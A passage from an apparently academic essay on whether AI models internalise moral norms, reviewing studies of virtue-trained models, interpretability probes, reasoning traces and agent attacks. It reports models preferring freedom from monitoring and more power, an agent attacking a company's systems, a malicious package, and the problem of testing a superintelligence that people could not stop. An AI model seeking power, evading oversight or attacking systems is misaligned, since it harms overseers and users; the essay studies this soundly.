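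The consequentialist training spread as well, so this result does not particularly support a Kantian view. The outlook that spread was the one the researchers had chosen, and the model did not reach it by reflecting on what agency requires. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and that training selected one of them.

The choice of character can have unwelcome effects. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) found in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* that models trained on a constitution of the virtues did especially well at refusing ordinary harmful requests. The more of this training they had, the more they also favoured things that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as freedom from monitoring and gaining more power. Models trained to be subordinate showed these preferences least, but users could more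 easily get them to help with harm. The result is less surprising than the title suggests, because the virtuous constitution explicitly encouraged autonomy and self-worth. A different account of virtue might put more weight on humility.

### What would count as knowing or being moved

Some researchers look for knowledge in a model's internal states instead of in its answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a simple classifier that read the internal states of Qwen 2.5 7B as it processed medical cases. Given a randomly chosen hazardous case and a randomly chosen harmless one, the classifier would rank the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. The model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper treats this difference of 53 percentage points as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

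But the two figures measure different things. A smoke alarm can detect smoke reliably and still miss most fires if it is set to go off only in thick smoke. It is also unclear whether the model knows everything a classifier can extract from it. If grasping a norm means being able to say correctly what it requires and why, then information that the model cannot use in its answers is not enough.

A model's written reasoning is not a perfect record of what moves it either. In the maze study, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the model stated a decision, its preference had usually settled hundreds of words or word fragments earlier. But when the researchers inserted part of the reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice tended to follow the inserted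 text, whereas direct edits to its internal states had a limited effect.

A better test of whether a norm moves a model is to change only the facts that matter to the norm and see whether the model's conduct changes. Opus 4.7 passed part of this test, because it attacked much less often when the notice forbade access. But it may have been responding to the prohibition rather than to the interests of the company's users. Learning that the company was real should have mattered to an agent that cared about those users, but it made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's conduct.

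The effect of a norm should also last. Mythos 5's response to a reminder faded within three turns. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that Rawls attributes a sense of justice to a person over a complete life. They doubt that present AI agents have such a sense, or that a language model on its own ever could. This is a higher standard than strong internalism, which implies only some motivation on one occasion. A model that obeys a norm only while the reminder is fresh may be moved by the norm, but no one could rely on the model to keep obeying it.

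Even if a model passed every such test, the philosophical dispute would remain open. If its conduct reliably followed its judgements about what it ought to do, an internalist could say that the judgements moved it, and an externalist could say that training had given it a desire to do what it ought to do.

These results may not hold for a superintelligence, for several reasons. The smaller models' trouble with mazes and bandits came partly from incompetence, which greater capability should reduce. Present models also learned much of what they know about conduct by imitating people, and developers might build later systems in other ways. Finally, none of these models could have taken something for itself and kept it; PyPI, for example, removed the malicious package within an hour.

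The most important thing to test is how a superintelligence would treat people once it no longer needed them and they could no longer stop it. This is also the hardest thing to test, because researchers would have to convince it beforehand that it was already in that situation, and a system far better than they are at weighing evidence would be very hard to fool.
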